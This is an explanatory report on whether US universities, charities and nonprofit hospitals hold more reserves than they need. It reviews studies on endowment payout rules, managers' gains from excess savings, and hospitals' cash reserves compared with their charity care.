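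Rosen and Sappington also criticized how the earlier study measured shocks. A university that kept its whole endowment in a savings certificate paying 3 percent would register a positive shock every year, although nothing surprising had happened. About 75 percent of the study's observations counted as positive shocks, including many years of disappointing returns, while the negative shocks came almost entirely from two crashes. They argued that comparing a few extreme losses with a mixture of good and mediocre years makes a study more likely to find a difference in responses.

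That criticism applies only if universities react to extreme changes and largely ignore ordinary ones. If payouts rose and fell in steady proportion to returns, the estimated effect would be the same on both sides of zero, whatever cutoff separated good years from bad. So even if the criticism is correct, universities may still abandon their rules in a crash.

Several other differences could explain the conflict:

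- **Institutions.** The earlier study covered only doctoral universities. Rosen and Sappington included smaller colleges, which may behave differently. They noted that restricting the sample to doctoral universities excludes nearly half of the institutions with endowments above $100 million.
- **Gifts.** They tracked the total value of the endowment, so a large unexpected gift counts as a positive shock. Brown and colleagues used investment returns alone. A university may start spending from a new gift sooner than it spends an investment gain.
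- **Comparisons.** Brown and colleagues compared universities of the same type in the same state and year. Rosen and Sappington adjusted only for the year and for each university's fixed characteristics.

When Rosen and Sappington applied the earlier study's measure to their own data, the difference between gains and losses was no longer statistically significant. They changed both the sample and the controls, so it is unclear which change mattered.

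Their estimates are also imprecise. The margin of error around the 13 percent figure runs from almost zero to more than 25 percent, so they could have missed a real difference between gains and losses. The figure is also surprisingly large, since under a three-year average a 10 percent fall should reduce the next year's payout by only about 3 percent. And they did not repeat the comparison between payouts and each university's stated rule, which is the strongest evidence in the earlier study.

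Both results can be true if most colleges follow their payout rules most of the time, but some research universities cut payouts below their rules in a crash. The evidence for these cuts comes from only two crashes. Neither study can show whether endowments are too large, because a university could respond to gains and losses in the same way and still always pay out very little.

### Record gains and job cuts in 2026

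Both studies end with the crash of 2008–2009. In the year to June 2026, by contrast, several rich universities made large investment gains while the federal government was cutting or threatening their research funding. Stanford earned 31.7 percent on an endowment that reached $61.5 billion, and the University of Pennsylvania earned 27.4 percent, according to Institutional Investor's *Elite Universities Boast Double-Digit Returns, But the Gains Aren’t Spread Equally*. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology earned 10.3 percent.

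Harvard's endowment earned 27.1 percent and rose from $56.9 billion to $68 billion, according to Harvard Magazine's *Harvard Stabilizes Finances With Strong Endowment Returns, Philanthropy* (2026). Its payout rose much less, from $2.5 billion (Harvard University, *fy25 financial overview*) to $2.6 billion, or 4.6 percent of the endowment's value at the start of the year. Harvard then decided not to increase the payout for the year to June 2027, because it expects to owe about $300 million in federal endowment tax. At $2.6 billion, the payout would be 3.8 percent of the larger endowment, or about 4.3 percent including the tax.

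Blonigen and Lee reported that Harvard meanwhile spent $104 million less on salaries and wages than the year before, after a hiring freeze, departures and restructuring. That summer its largest faculty, the Faculty of Arts and Sciences, eliminated 165 more positions to save roughly $20 million a year. Harvard's chief financial officer and treasurer wrote that the surplus and the smaller workforce "sit uneasily together".

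The endowment did not make up for the lost federal money. Harvard's total research activity fell from $1.4 billion to $1.2 billion, according to The Harvard Crimson. The university paid for roughly $400 million of the $1.2 billion itself, and the rounded figures don't show an increase from the year before. In Harvard's *fy25 financial report*, university officials had called the endowment "a covenant across generations" and denied that it was a source of short-term relief.

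Harvard had reasons for caution. In the Harvard Gazette's *‘Our focus has been on resiliency.’* (2026), chief financial officer Ritu Kalra said that the surplus would cover only five days of operations and that "markets can take back what they give". A university that hires permanent staff after one good year may have to dismiss them after a bad one. But this is a stronger argument against permanent commitments than against temporary support for research or for jobs that a federal dispute has put at risk. Harvard also had $3 billion in readily available funds for its operations, up from $2 billion two years earlier.

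Washington University in St. Louis reported an even larger increase, 37.3 percent, which brought its endowment to $17.7 billion (Rinke, 2026, *WashU reports over $4 billion endowment increase and budget surplus*). The university had expected a $7.4 million deficit but ended the year with a $112 million surplus. Its chancellor, Andrew Martin, credited strong results at the medical campus and "fiscal discipline", which included layoffs.

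The university had announced the layoffs the previous autumn, months before the rocket company SpaceX went public and produced a 3,000 percent return on the university's investment in it. The university therefore did not know, when it announced them, that it was about to become much richer. Martin has since called for continued discipline and promised more details in the coming months about how the university would use the gain.

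### What donor restrictions explain

Both universities pointed out that donors have restricted much of the money to particular purposes. A fifth of Harvard's endowment funds have no donor restrictions, but most of that money is allocated to particular schools or units, according to Harvard Magazine, and less than 5 percent of the endowment is free to support programs across the university.

Because of these restrictions, a university can have a surplus and still be short of money for general purposes. Harvard's overall surplus of $100 million combined a surplus of about $180 million in restricted money with a deficit of about $80 million in unrestricted money. Harvard could not simply use the restricted surplus to cover the unrestricted deficit.

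The same thing happened within the Faculty of Arts and Sciences. *FAS Unrestricted Reserves Decline Amid Record Fundraising Year* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026) reports that its unrestricted reserves fell from $207 million in 2023 to $112 million in 2026, below its target of $175 million. Its restricted reserves grew to $926 million. The faculty had used some of its unrestricted reserves to support research after the federal cuts, so it had a buffer, but a small one. Record fundraising of $792 million, which includes Harvard's engineering school, did not solve the problem. Small gifts, which provide most of the faculty's unrestricted donations, have been declining for 10 to 20 years.

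Donor restrictions do not explain how much a university takes from its endowment in total, because donors usually specify what their money is for and leave the payout rate to the board. A board that pays 4 percent from a scholarship fund could often pay 5 percent and still spend every dollar on scholarships. If general funds had been covering some of those scholarships, the higher payout would free that money for other uses. This works less well for narrow purposes. A fund for a single professorship may already cover the professor's whole salary, so a larger payout would have no permitted use.

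John Griffith, an investment adviser, recommends that colleges pay as many costs as they legally can from restricted funds and let their unrestricted funds grow. He says in Institutional Investor's *More Small Schools Turn to Restricted Funds* that richer institutions have always done this. To that extent, how much unrestricted money a university has depends on its own choices.

Donors also leave some endowment money unrestricted. If 20 percent of Harvard's endowment by value was unrestricted at the start of the year, that part was worth about $11.4 billion. Harvard could then have covered its unrestricted deficit by raising the payout from that part from 4.6 percent to about 5.3 percent, though it would have needed to draw on money allocated to individual schools. Washington University had even more freedom, since 37 percent of its endowed funds had no donor restrictions in 2025, according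 to Rinke. At that share, it now has about $6.5 billion of unrestricted endowment, more than its annual budget of $5.48 billion.

Poorer colleges face much tighter limits. Colleges with endowments of up to $100 million paid out an average of 5.5 percent in the year to June 2025, compared with 4.9 percent for all institutions. *Cash-strapped colleges are draining their endowments to survive* (Rembert, 2026) cites a consulting firm's estimates that nearly 200 private colleges borrowed in 2025 from restricted funds, which donors had set aside for other purposes, up from about 130 in 2021. Some didn't realize they had done so until an audit, because the law does not require them to keep restricted money in separate accounts.

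Hiram College in Ohio, which has about 1,000 students, took more than $47 million from an endowment of $56 million, including money that donors had reserved for specific purposes. It is now negotiating a repayment plan with the state attorney general's office. Avila University in Kansas City went to court before spending restricted money, and in 2023 a judge loosened the restrictions on 97 funds worth $6.4 million in total. Its chief operating officer says its finances have improved since then. Other colleges that drew down their endowments, including Martin University in Indiana and Notre Dame College in Ohio, closed anyway.

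## Whether managers and staff gain from excess savings

Nobody on a nonprofit's staff can take its surplus as profit, but managers and staff may still benefit when the organization keeps more than it needs. A large fund protects their jobs in a bad year, can pay for higher salaries and better offices, and makes them less dependent on donors who might stop giving. The benefit can take several forms:

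- Managers can pay themselves more. Charities report top salaries on their tax returns, so this is the easiest form to study.
- They can work less hard, take fewer risks and enjoy more secure jobs, which leaves almost no trace in the accounts.
- They can enlarge the organization, or its fund, because they enjoy running something big. From outside, this looks much like useful expansion.
- Professors, doctors or curators can steer the organization toward work that they value more than its donors or customers do.

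In *The Governance of Not-For-Profit Firms* (2002), the economist Edward Glaeser argued that wealth gradually shifts control from donors to staff. In Glaeser's model, the manager weighs the wishes of donors, customers and staff. A poor organization has to please donors and customers to survive, but a rich one is freer to please its staff. Donors also lose influence when the founders who chose the board and kept paying the bills die. Glaeser expected staff to take much of their gain in forms other than money, because a board can see a salary more easily than a light workload. Some would accept lower pay for more say over their work. If he is right, studies of pay will miss much of the gain.

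### How researchers identify an excess

The best-known attempt to measure these gains is Core, Guay and Verdi's *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms* (2006). They used tax returns from 8,727 US nonprofits for 1992 to 2001, mostly organizations with more than $10 million in assets. Over 60 percent of the observations came from health and education, and they excluded grant-making foundations. They counted cash, savings and investment securities as endowment and divided it by annual expenses. The median endowment was about half a year's expenses.

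They then predicted how much each organization would normally hold. One with unpredictable income needs a bigger reserve, while one that is large or able to borrow needs less. Their estimates for all years together give this formula:

normal endowment = constant + 11.56 × *v* − 0.41 × log(revenue) − 0.49 × *d* − 6.75 × *v* × *d* + adjustments for state, industry and year

Here *v* is the standard deviation of revenue over five years divided by its average, and *d* is 1 if the organization has had debt in the past ten years and 0 if not. Suppose *v* is 0.1 at one organization and 0.3 at another that is otherwise the same. The formula predicts that the second will hold 2.3 more years of expenses if neither has borrowed, and about one more year if both have.

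An organization's excess endowment is the amount it holds above the formula's prediction. If the formula predicts two years of expenses and the organization holds five, the excess is three years. The main tests compare the quarter of organizations with the largest excess to all the others.

The formula explains only about 24 percent of the variation in endowments, so the "excess" includes the effects of everything the formula omits, such as a generous founder, a planned building or a long run of good investments. Core and colleagues considered three explanations. The organization might be saving to grow, its donors might monitor managers well enough to trust them with more money, or managers might be hoarding for their own benefit.

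### Whether the savings pay for growth

An organization saving for a new building should eventually spend the money, but most did not do so within five years. Of the organizations that entered the top quarter for excess endowment, 74.7 percent of those still in the data ranked there a year later, and 62.2 percent did after five years. Core and colleagues cited a study of companies in which only 39 percent of those with the most excess cash still ranked that high after five years.

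They also split the top quarter into organizations that were still there two years later and organizations that had dropped out. The table shows how much faster each group grew than organizations outside the top quarter, as a percentage of a year's expenses:

| Growth measured | Stayed in the top quarter | Dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and equipment, one year | 0.1 (not significant) | 5.1 |
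| Spending on programs, one year | 0.7 | 7.0 |
| Buildings and equipment, two years | 0.3 (not significant) | 9.9 |
| Spending on programs, two years | −0.2 (not significant) | 15.9 |

Core and colleagues concluded that growth explains few of the excess endowments. But this test is partly circular. An organization that spends its savings on a building will tend to drop out of the top quarter, and so will one that expands its programs, because higher expenses reduce the number of years its endowment would cover. The figures on persistence don't have this problem, though five years may be too short for a very large project.

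### Program spending and executive pay

If good monitoring explained the excess, organizations with large endowments should spend at least as much of their budgets on charitable programs as others do. In fact, they spent a smaller share on programs and paid their leaders more. Core and colleagues repeated the comparison for 1998 to 2001 using only assets free of donor restrictions, and the differences were larger:

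| Measure | Average in the full sample | Difference for the top quarter | Difference using unrestricted assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of expenses spent on programs | 81.3% | −1.8 points | −3.3 points |
| Chief executive's pay | $203,000 | +8% | +16% |
| Officers' and directors' pay as a share of expenses | 2.9% | +0.4 points | +0.6 points |

These amounts are modest. Eight percent of the average chief executive's pay is about $16,000 a year. At an organization with the median budget of $18 million, the estimates imply about $320,000 less for programs and $70,000 more for officers and directors. At most a quarter of the reduction in program spending therefore went to officers and directors, and the rest went to other administration and fundraising.

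Core and colleagues compared organizations with similar expenses in the same industry, state and year, and adjusted for donations, so the 8 percent is not explained by larger organizations generally paying their managers more. They also checked whether rich charities looked wasteful only because poorer ones exaggerated their program spending to look efficient. They separated out the charities that received donations but implausibly reported no fundraising costs, and found that rich charities had lower program spending both in that group and among the rest.

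Some organizations might also have seemed to have large endowments only because their expenses were low. In a draft of the same study, *Agency problems of excess endowment holdings in not-for-profit firms*, Core, Guay and Verdi (2004) measured the endowment without dividing it by expenses, and the results held.

Two innocent explanations are harder to dismiss. Looking after a large fund takes work, so an organization with one may need more administrators and a more skilled chief executive. A talented manager may also have built the fund and earned higher pay for it. Core and colleagues replied that organizations with excess endowments are less efficient and mostly don't grow, so they show no sign of better management. But a manager who is good at investing could raise the endowment without improving efficiency or growth.

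The result for officers and directors is the least certain of the three. The share of expenses that went to them was also higher at organizations with much less than the predicted endowment, perhaps because a struggling charity needs skilled fundraisers. When Core and colleagues left out health organizations, the difference between the top quarter and the rest was no longer significant, though it was still significant for unrestricted assets.

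Calabrese and Gupta (2019) retested the original study's findings in *A Replication of “Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-profit Firms”*. They confirmed that excess endowments were not linked to growth in program spending but were linked to higher pay for chief executives and other managers. Contrary to the original study, they found that organizations with persistent excess endowments added more buildings and equipment. This could mean that the organizations were expanding their services or that their managers liked new buildings.

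Calabrese and Gupta then changed the model to fit the theory better, and most of the results reversed. Excess endowments were now associated with a larger share of spending on programs, faster growth in programs and buildings, and falling pay. They concluded that the evidence for agency costs was weaker than the original study suggested. The link between savings and pay withstands the objection about size, but it depends on the choice of model, so it is weak evidence that managers profit.

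### Whether stronger oversight makes a difference

If managers take advantage of savings, they should do so more where oversight is weaker. Fisman and Hubbard scored each US state from 0 to 8 by the number of legal powers its attorney general had over charities, such as the power to issue subpoenas or require regular reports. Alabama scored 0 and California 8. The scores came from a 1974 survey, but Fisman and Hubbard reported that the laws had barely changed since.

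Fisman and Hubbard (2005), in *Precautionary savings and the governance of nonprofit organizations*, found that managers' pay followed donations more closely in states with weak oversight. Nonprofits there also put a smaller share of donations into their endowments. Their explanation is that donors weigh a reserve's usefulness against the risk of misuse. A reserve saves managers from having to ask for money whenever an unexpected need arises, but donors who cannot rely on the state to police managers prefer the charity to spend the money soon.

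Core and colleagues pointed out in their 2004 draft that the finding on pay could have an innocent explanation. A board may raise a chief executive's pay along with donations to reward fundraising, and boards in states with weak oversight may rely more on such incentives as a substitute for monitoring by the state.

In earlier work, Fisman and Hubbard found no clear relationship between oversight and the size of endowments. The median nonprofit held net assets worth 1.05 years of expenses both in states that scored 0 for oversight and in states that scored 8. One possible reason is that donors give less to poorly supervised charities, which reduces both their budgets and their endowments. Nonprofits in states with stronger oversight did get a slightly larger share of their revenue from donations. The average share was 14 percent, and each additional oversight power was associated with a share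 about 0.4 percentage points higher, after adjusting for industry, size and state income.

These results make excess savings harder to identify. If donors allow large savings mainly where they trust the managers, many of the biggest funds will belong to well-run organizations.

### What changes when a foundation's last donor dies

A donor's death allows a cleaner test because it removes a monitor at a more or less random time. Galle (2021), in *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, applied this test to private foundations, which are grant-making charities typically funded by one person or a few people. Foundations without living donors may differ from others in many ways, since they tend to be older and may employ more professionals. Galle therefore followed the same foundations over time and looked for a sudden change when the last living donor died, since a foundation's mission and its staff's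 skills are unlikely to change abruptly at that moment.

The data came from the *Foundation Directory*, which lists the donors of larger foundations and whether they are still alive. Galle had about 29,000 observations of more than 6,000 foundations between 1960 and 1998. The directory appeared only about every three years, so the timing is approximate.

After the last donor's death, the share of spending that went on overhead, meaning costs other than grants, rose by about 12 percent, or 2 percentage points from an average of 16.5 percent. The payout rate fell by about 7 percent, or 0.6 points from an average of 9.1 percent. For a foundation with $100 million, this means about $600,000 less in grants each year. Both estimates are imprecise, with margins of error running from 4 to 21 percent for the rise in overhead and from 2 to 12 percent for the fall in payouts.

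Galle estimated that having a living donor reduced a foundation's overhead costs by about 14 percent, so falling grants alone do not explain why overhead rose as a share of spending. One innocent explanation is that donors may do unpaid work that the foundation must later pay someone else to do. If this fully explained the increase, costs should also rise when a foundation goes from two living donors to one. Galle found no significant increase in that case, but the margin of error was wide enough to allow for a substantial one. A better check used only foundations that already paid their officers while the donor was alive. Overhead still rose in this group, which makes the loss of unpaid work a less likely explanation.

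Some donors may also want the foundation to employ their children, in which case they intended the higher overhead. Galle could not rule this out, but cited two earlier findings as evidence that donors usually dislike such spending. When states gave donors the right to sue a foundation's managers, overhead and executive pay fell by 5 to 10 percent, though the same laws often made other changes. And when a university president appeared on a published list of the ten best paid, donations to the university fell and the president's pay grew more slowly, which suggests that donors object to high pay when they notice it.

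The fall in payouts is harder to interpret. A living donor can spend freely because she can always add more money, whereas managers can spend only what the foundation has. Galle replied that donors should then spend less as they approach death, but their spending rose in their last years. That rise also makes the later fall look larger. The donor may also leave the foundation a bequest, which lowers the payout rate until grants catch up, even if the managers change nothing. A bequest alone would not explain why payouts kept falling for years after the death, to roughly the legal minimum of 5 percent.

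Galle repeated both tests on a smaller sample with more financial information. Overhead rose by about 23 percent, a clearly significant increase. The estimated fall in payouts was similar to that in the first test but no longer significant, probably because there were fewer than 5,000 observations. The overhead result is the strongest evidence that managers behave differently when a donor stops watching. It does not show that they waste the money, since higher overhead can pay for expertise that the donor was too frugal to buy.

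### How well managers invest the money

Managers who benefit from having a fund may not care much how well it performs, and few donors will notice poor returns. Lo and colleagues found that US nonprofit endowments earned an average of 4.3 percent a year after costs between 2008 and 2020. A cautious passive portfolio with 60 percent in shares and the rest in bonds, real estate and cash earned 6.7 percent.

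Small funds account for most of the shortfall. Endowments ended the period about 20 percentage points behind the passive portfolio if every fund counts equally, but about 5 points ahead if funds are weighted by size. The smallest funds kept more than a third of their money in cash and bonds, compared with 4 percent for the largest, and often picked individual shares instead of buying diversified funds. About 60 percent of endowments had no outside adviser, and they earned 0.4 percentage points less a year than the rest. Much of this looks like inexperience. The very rich organizations that attract most criticism for hoarding generally invested well.

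Endowments also earned lower returns where administration took a larger share of spending, where a larger share of employees earned over $100,000, and where fewer board members were independent. Lo and colleagues compared funds of similar size in the same sector, so neither size nor sector explains these patterns. But returns were higher where the chief executive took a larger share of the pay of officers and directors, which in companies tends to go with poor performance.

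Lo and colleagues stressed that these are associations. A careless board might tolerate both high costs and bad investments, without either causing the other. They also found that organizations with an endowment increased their charitable spending faster than organizations of the same size without one. This finding doesn't show whether an excessive endowment also helps.

### How staff can change an organization's purpose

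Tax returns provide little evidence of whether staff have changed what an organization does. Glaeser looked for evidence in the history of several kinds of nonprofits. In 1890, university trustees freely dismissed professors for opinions they disliked, even religious opinions unrelated to the professors' teaching. Between 1900 and 1960, professors and senior administrators gained control, and universities turned toward research. Hospitals began as charities for the poor in which doctors often had little say. As hospitals grew richer, the leading ones became research hospitals that reflected the interests of their most eminent doctors. When their finances later worsened, they paid more attention to what customers wanted.

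Art museums hold most of their wealth in paintings, which they cannot easily spend. They still need donations to buy new works, and their curators have gained much less power than professors or doctors have. This fits the idea that staff gain control when an organization has money it can spend freely. But Glaeser chose these cases to illustrate a model, and other changes could explain them. For example, universities would probably have given researchers more influence anyway once governments began paying for research.

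The model also predicts that benefits will go to staff who deal directly with the manager, share the manager's profession, or can embarrass the manager in the press. That may help explain why universities spared administrators when they cut other staff after investment losses, although professors, who should also have had influence, lost jobs.

Glaeser thought the harm was modest overall, because looting of endowments was very rare and competition for customers and donors kept most nonprofits reasonably close to their missions. Some of the changes may have benefited the public. A donor who wanted to educate undergraduates loses something when a university puts more of its effort into research, but people elsewhere may gain from the discoveries. A study of overhead or executive pay would not detect this shift, because teaching and research both count as program spending.

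## Nonprofit hospitals' reserves compared with their charity care

Nonprofit hospitals earn most of their revenue by treating patients, and insurers or government programs usually pay the bills. Their surpluses therefore come from operations as well as from investments. Money earned from patients carries no donor restrictions, so a hospital's board can often spend its surplus more freely than a university's board can. Hospitals make up about 1 percent of US tax-exempt organizations but hold nearly a quarter of the assets, according to the Brookings study *The governance costs of hospitals without owners*. Nonprofit hospitals compete with for-profit hospitals that treat similar patients and file the same financial reports, so researchers can compare organizations with and without owners.

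Critics say nonprofit hospitals save money they should spend on treating people who cannot pay. Charity care is free or discounted treatment for patients who qualify under a hospital's financial assistance policy. Community benefit is a wider category that also includes training doctors, research, public health programs and losses on patients in Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes.

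### How much hospitals hold

Lenders and rating agencies judge a hospital's reserves by its days of cash on hand, meaning how long it could pay its bills with no income:

days of cash on hand = unrestricted cash and investments ÷ (yearly operating costs, without depreciation ÷ 365)

Nonprofit hospitals had about $447 billion in investment assets in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonprofit Hospitals, Tax Benefits, and Charity Care* (2026). Industry figures in Becker's Hospital Review's *Where nonprofit hospitals are spending federal tax dollars* suggest that they spent about $986 billion that year, or $2.7 billion a day. At that rate, the investments would cover roughly 165 days of spending. The true figure would be lower if donors had restricted some of the investments, and higher if depreciation were excluded from the costs.

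That is less than half a year's expenses, while Harvard's endowment would cover about ten years. By this measure, hospitals as a group are not especially rich, but they differ widely. In 2022, most nonprofit hospitals and systems had "strong" reserves and about one in ten were "vulnerable", according to *Most Nonprofit Hospitals and Health Systems Had “Strong” Days of Cash* (2024), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF.

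### What the tax exemption requires

From 1956 to 1969, the IRS expected a charitable hospital to treat people who could not pay "to the extent of its financial ability", according to the Joint Committee on Taxation's *Description of H.R. 9504, the “Tax Exempt Hospital Transparency Act”* (2026). Under that rule, a hospital that grew richer would have had to do more for the poor. In 1969, after Medicare and Medicaid had greatly reduced the number of patients without insurance, the IRS replaced it with the community benefit standard. A hospital can now support its claim to exemption in several ways:

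- keeping an emergency room open to everyone, whether or not they can pay
- having an independent board drawn from the community
- letting any qualified doctor in the area practice there
- providing charity care
- using surplus funds to improve care, expand its facilities, or support training and research

The last item means that a new building can count in a hospital's favor, even if it attracts mainly well-insured patients.

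Under section 501(r) of the tax code, which the Affordable Care Act added in 2010, nonprofit hospitals must also assess their community's health needs every three years, publish a financial assistance policy, charge patients who qualify for help no more than they generally bill for insured patients, and make reasonable efforts to find out whether patients qualify before suing them or selling their debts. A hospital that fails to do so can lose its exemption, though the IRS audits few charities. Neither the 1969 standard nor section 501(r) sets a minimum amount of charity care, and federal law lets each hospital decide who qualifies.

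In July 2026, a House committee voted 25 to 15 along party lines to approve a bill that would make hospitals report how many applications for assistance they receive, grant and deny (Romney, Schroeder and Kwon, 2026, *House Committee Advances New Reporting Requirements for Tax-Exempt Hospitals*). The bill would not set a minimum amount of charity care.

### Whether charity care rises with profits

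The best-known evidence that hospitals save their surpluses instead of giving more care away comes from Jenkins and Ho (2023), in *Nonprofit Hospitals*. They compared the finances of 2,219 nonprofit and 564 for-profit hospitals in 2012 and 2019. "Profit" here means revenue minus expenses. The averages for nonprofit hospitals come from Rice University's *Nonprofit hospitals use proceeds to boost cash reserves* (2023) and, for charity care, from Healthcare Dive:

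| Average per nonprofit hospital | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | $43.0 million | $58.6 million |
| Cash reserves | $133.3 million | $224.3 million |
| Charity care | $6.7 million | $6.4 million |

Nonprofit hospitals' reserves were 20 times their annual charity care in 2012 and 35 times in 2019. Each additional dollar of annual profit was associated with $1.73 more in reserves, according to Tradeoffs' *How Charitable are Nonprofit Hospitals?* (2023). The figure can exceed a dollar because a hospital that becomes more profitable may earn the extra money for several years. Changes in profit had no statistically significant association with changes in charity care.

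The average hospital added $91 million to its reserves over the seven years, or about a quarter of the roughly $360 million it earned, assuming profits rose steadily. The rest presumably went to buildings, equipment and debt.

The American Hospital Association's *What Recent Health Affairs Piece Gets Wrong About Hospital Finances* (2023) objected that the study's data source overstates profits, but that would not affect the figures for reserves. Its stronger objection is that the Affordable Care Act gave many people insurance during these years, so fewer patients needed charity care. Recent experience also suggests that charity care depends on need. In early 2026, as people lost coverage, bad debt and charity care grew in every region and in hospitals of every size, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The Hospital Bad Debt and Charity Care Crisis*.

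*Association of State Medicaid Expansion With Hospital Community Benefit Spending* found that hospitals that saved money when more patients had insurance generally did not spend it on other help for their communities. Charity care fell in states that expanded Medicaid, but losses on Medicaid patients rose to offset this. Even the hospitals that came out ahead did not necessarily increase their direct community spending.

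For-profit hospitals' reserves grew by $1.92 for each extra dollar of profit, more than nonprofit hospitals' did, and their charity care rose by two cents, according to the health news site DistilINFO. Because hospitals with owners also built up reserves, it is harder to blame nonprofit hospitals' reserves on their lack of owners. Jenkins and Ho therefore show that nonprofit hospitals didn't use extra profit for charity care, but not that having owners would have made them save less of that profit.

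### Comparing hospitals with and without owners

The Brookings study used data for 2012 to 2017 to compare nonprofit hospitals with for-profit hospitals of similar size, location, patients and teaching role. The nonprofits held about six times as much cash and provided about 36 percent more charity care. They also invested 104 percent more in land and buildings. Their operating margins, meaning profit from operations as a share of revenue, were about 5 percentage points lower.

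A for-profit hospital can hold less cash for good reasons. It can raise money from shareholders in an emergency, and a chain may keep its cash at headquarters, where it would not appear in a single hospital's report. When 89 hospitals became for-profit, their cash fell by about 60 percent of the typical holding within a year. This suggests they had not needed all of that cash for current operations, though the new owners may have used some to repay debt or moved it to the parent company.

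The 36 percent figure also gives a rough estimate of how much extra charity care the tax exemption leads to. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates for 2021 of $15.7 billion in charity care and $37.4 billion in federal, state and local tax benefits. If nonprofit hospitals provided 36 percent more charity care than they would have as businesses, about $4 billion of it was extra. This estimate leaves out other benefits, such as training more doctors and running unprofitable services.

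Whether nonprofit hospitals provide more charity care than for-profit hospitals depends on which hospitals one compares. One study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that nonprofits spent $2.30 of every $100 in expenses on charity care, while for-profits spent $3.80. Another adjusted for size, location and teaching status and found no significant difference overall, though small nonprofits gave more than small for-profits and large nonprofits gave less than large for-profits.

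Weak pressure from outsiders may help explain why nonprofit managers can hold so much cash. *Control Without Ownership* found that nonprofit hospitals with poor financial results were half as likely as for-profit ones to be taken over, and that their chief executives' pay and job security depended less on performance. This fits Fama and Jensen's argument that the threat of a takeover disciplines managers.

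### How the definition of benefit changes the answer

The American Hospital Association and the Lown Institute, a think tank critical of hospitals, use much the same tax filings but reach opposite conclusions. EY's *Estimates of the value of federal tax exemptions and community benefits* (2025), prepared for the association, valued hospitals' benefits to their communities at $148.9 billion in 2022, more than eleven times the federal tax the hospitals avoided. The Lown Institute's *Hospital Fair Share Spending, 2026* (2026) found that 52 percent of 3,037 hospitals gave back less than they received in tax exemptions.

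EY and Lown both count charity care, unprofitable services that the community needs, health programs, gifts to other charities and "community building" such as housing. Only EY counts research, training, losses on Medicaid and Medicare patients, and unpaid bills from patients who probably qualified for charity care.

| What counts as benefit | Benefit | Tax exemptions | Benefit per dollar of exemption |
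|---|---|---|---|
| EY's full list, against federal taxes only (2022) | $148.9 billion | $13.2 billion | $11.28 |
| EY's full list, against all taxes (2022) | $148.9 billion | $54.4 billion | $2.74 |
| EY's list without Medicare losses, unpaid bills and community building (2022) | $108.5 billion | $54.4 billion | $1.99 |
| Lown's list (2023) | $37.1 billion | $38.8 billion | $0.96 |
| Charity care only (2021) | $15.7 billion | $37.4 billion | $0.42 |

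EY's estimate of total tax exemptions is higher than Lown's, so the disagreement comes almost entirely from what each counts as benefit.

Medicaid losses are the hardest item to classify. The Lown Institute's *Making the hospital tax exemption work for communities* (2025) argues that most hospitals recover these losses by charging private insurers more, and that a hospital with high costs reports a bigger loss without providing more help. But a hospital that turned Medicaid patients away would report no loss, so ignoring the losses gives no credit to hospitals that accept many poor patients.

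The case for counting Medicare losses is weaker. Medicare insures older people of all incomes, and the IRS does not treat these losses as community benefit. Graham reports in *The Hospital Cost Crisis* (2026) that Medicare pays hospitals 5 to 8 percent more than the extra cost of treating its patients. A hospital shows a loss only when it also assigns those patients a share of its fixed costs.

Research and training have value, but Lown excludes them because they don't always benefit the hospital's neighbors and because Medicare already pays for some of the training. The Cleveland Clinic responded to Lown by calling itself a community asset with "no owners, investors, or stockholders" that reinvests any surplus in patient care, research and education, according to HealthLeaders. Reinvestment keeps the money within the organization's mission, but it doesn't show the public whether the next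 building is worth more than the charity care the same money could have paid for.

National totals also hide differences between hospitals. In Lown's 2026 figures, some hospitals gave back a combined $15.5 billion less than their tax exemptions were worth, while the others gave back $13.8 billion more. Extra giving by a hospital in one city does little for an uninsured patient in another.

### Why hospitals keep reserves

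Hospitals borrow to build, often with tax-exempt bonds, and a hospital with more days of cash can usually get a better credit rating and pay less interest, so even a financially secure hospital has a reason to save. It can borrow cheaply for a new building and leave its own money in investments that earn more. The Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that tax-exempt borrowing was worth $9.4 billion to hospitals in 2022, including these investment profits. Another estimate, for 2021, was $2.1 billion without them.

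Reserves also protect against losses, and many hospitals have thin margins. *Nonprofit hospital recovery may have peaked, Fitch warns* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports a median operating margin of 1.5 percent in fiscal 2025 among 222 nonprofit hospitals and systems that the agency Fitch rates. Graham gives an average of 6.4 percent for hospitals in 2024. The two figures cover different groups, and an average can be well above the median if the largest hospitals are the most profitable.

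Hospitals can start losing money quickly, as many did after the pandemic began. More than half of the hospitals in a monthly industry survey lost money on operations in 2022, and some of the largest nonprofit systems had net losses of well over $1 billion, according to the American Hospital Association's *The Essential Role of Financial Reserves in Not-for-Profit Healthcare*. Staff shortages and rising costs contributed to the losses.

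Hospitals now face cuts in public funding as well. The 2025 federal budget law will reduce Medicaid funding by a projected 10 to 18 percent, according to the union National Nurses United (2026). Extra federal subsidies for private insurance have also expired, and hospitals report more uninsured patients (Halleman, 2026, *Hospitals feel the pinch as more patients lose insurance*). Patients will therefore need more charity care while hospitals have less income to pay for it.

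A hospital's reserves determine how long it can cover losses. A yearly loss equal to 5 percent of expenses would use up enough cash to run the hospital for about 18 days. Without investment returns, a hospital with enough cash for 165 days of expenses could cover that loss for nine years, while one with enough for 30 days would run out in less than two.

Many hospitals are close to that second case. Nearly half of US hospitals and health systems were losing money in late 2026 (LaPointe, 2026, *Margins hit new low as hospitals brace for uninsured surge*). Over 40 percent of rural hospitals operate at a loss (Scheetz, 2026, *Over 40% of rural hospitals operate at a loss*). Meanwhile, Fitch found that financially stronger providers were getting a growing share of the improvement in margins.

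National Nurses United identified 602 financially vulnerable hospitals with combined losses of $10.16 billion, about 2 percent of nonprofit hospitals' investment assets. But those assets belong to separate organizations, and federal tax law does not require a rich hospital system to rescue a failing hospital elsewhere. The sector can therefore hold hundreds of billions of dollars while some of its hospitals close for lack of cash.

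### State minimums for charity care

Federal law sets no minimum for charity care, but some states do. Texas requires nonprofit hospitals to spend 5 percent of net patient revenue on community benefits, including 4 percent on charity care, according to the Congressional Research Service. That 4 percent is well above the national average for charity care in the studies the Service cites.

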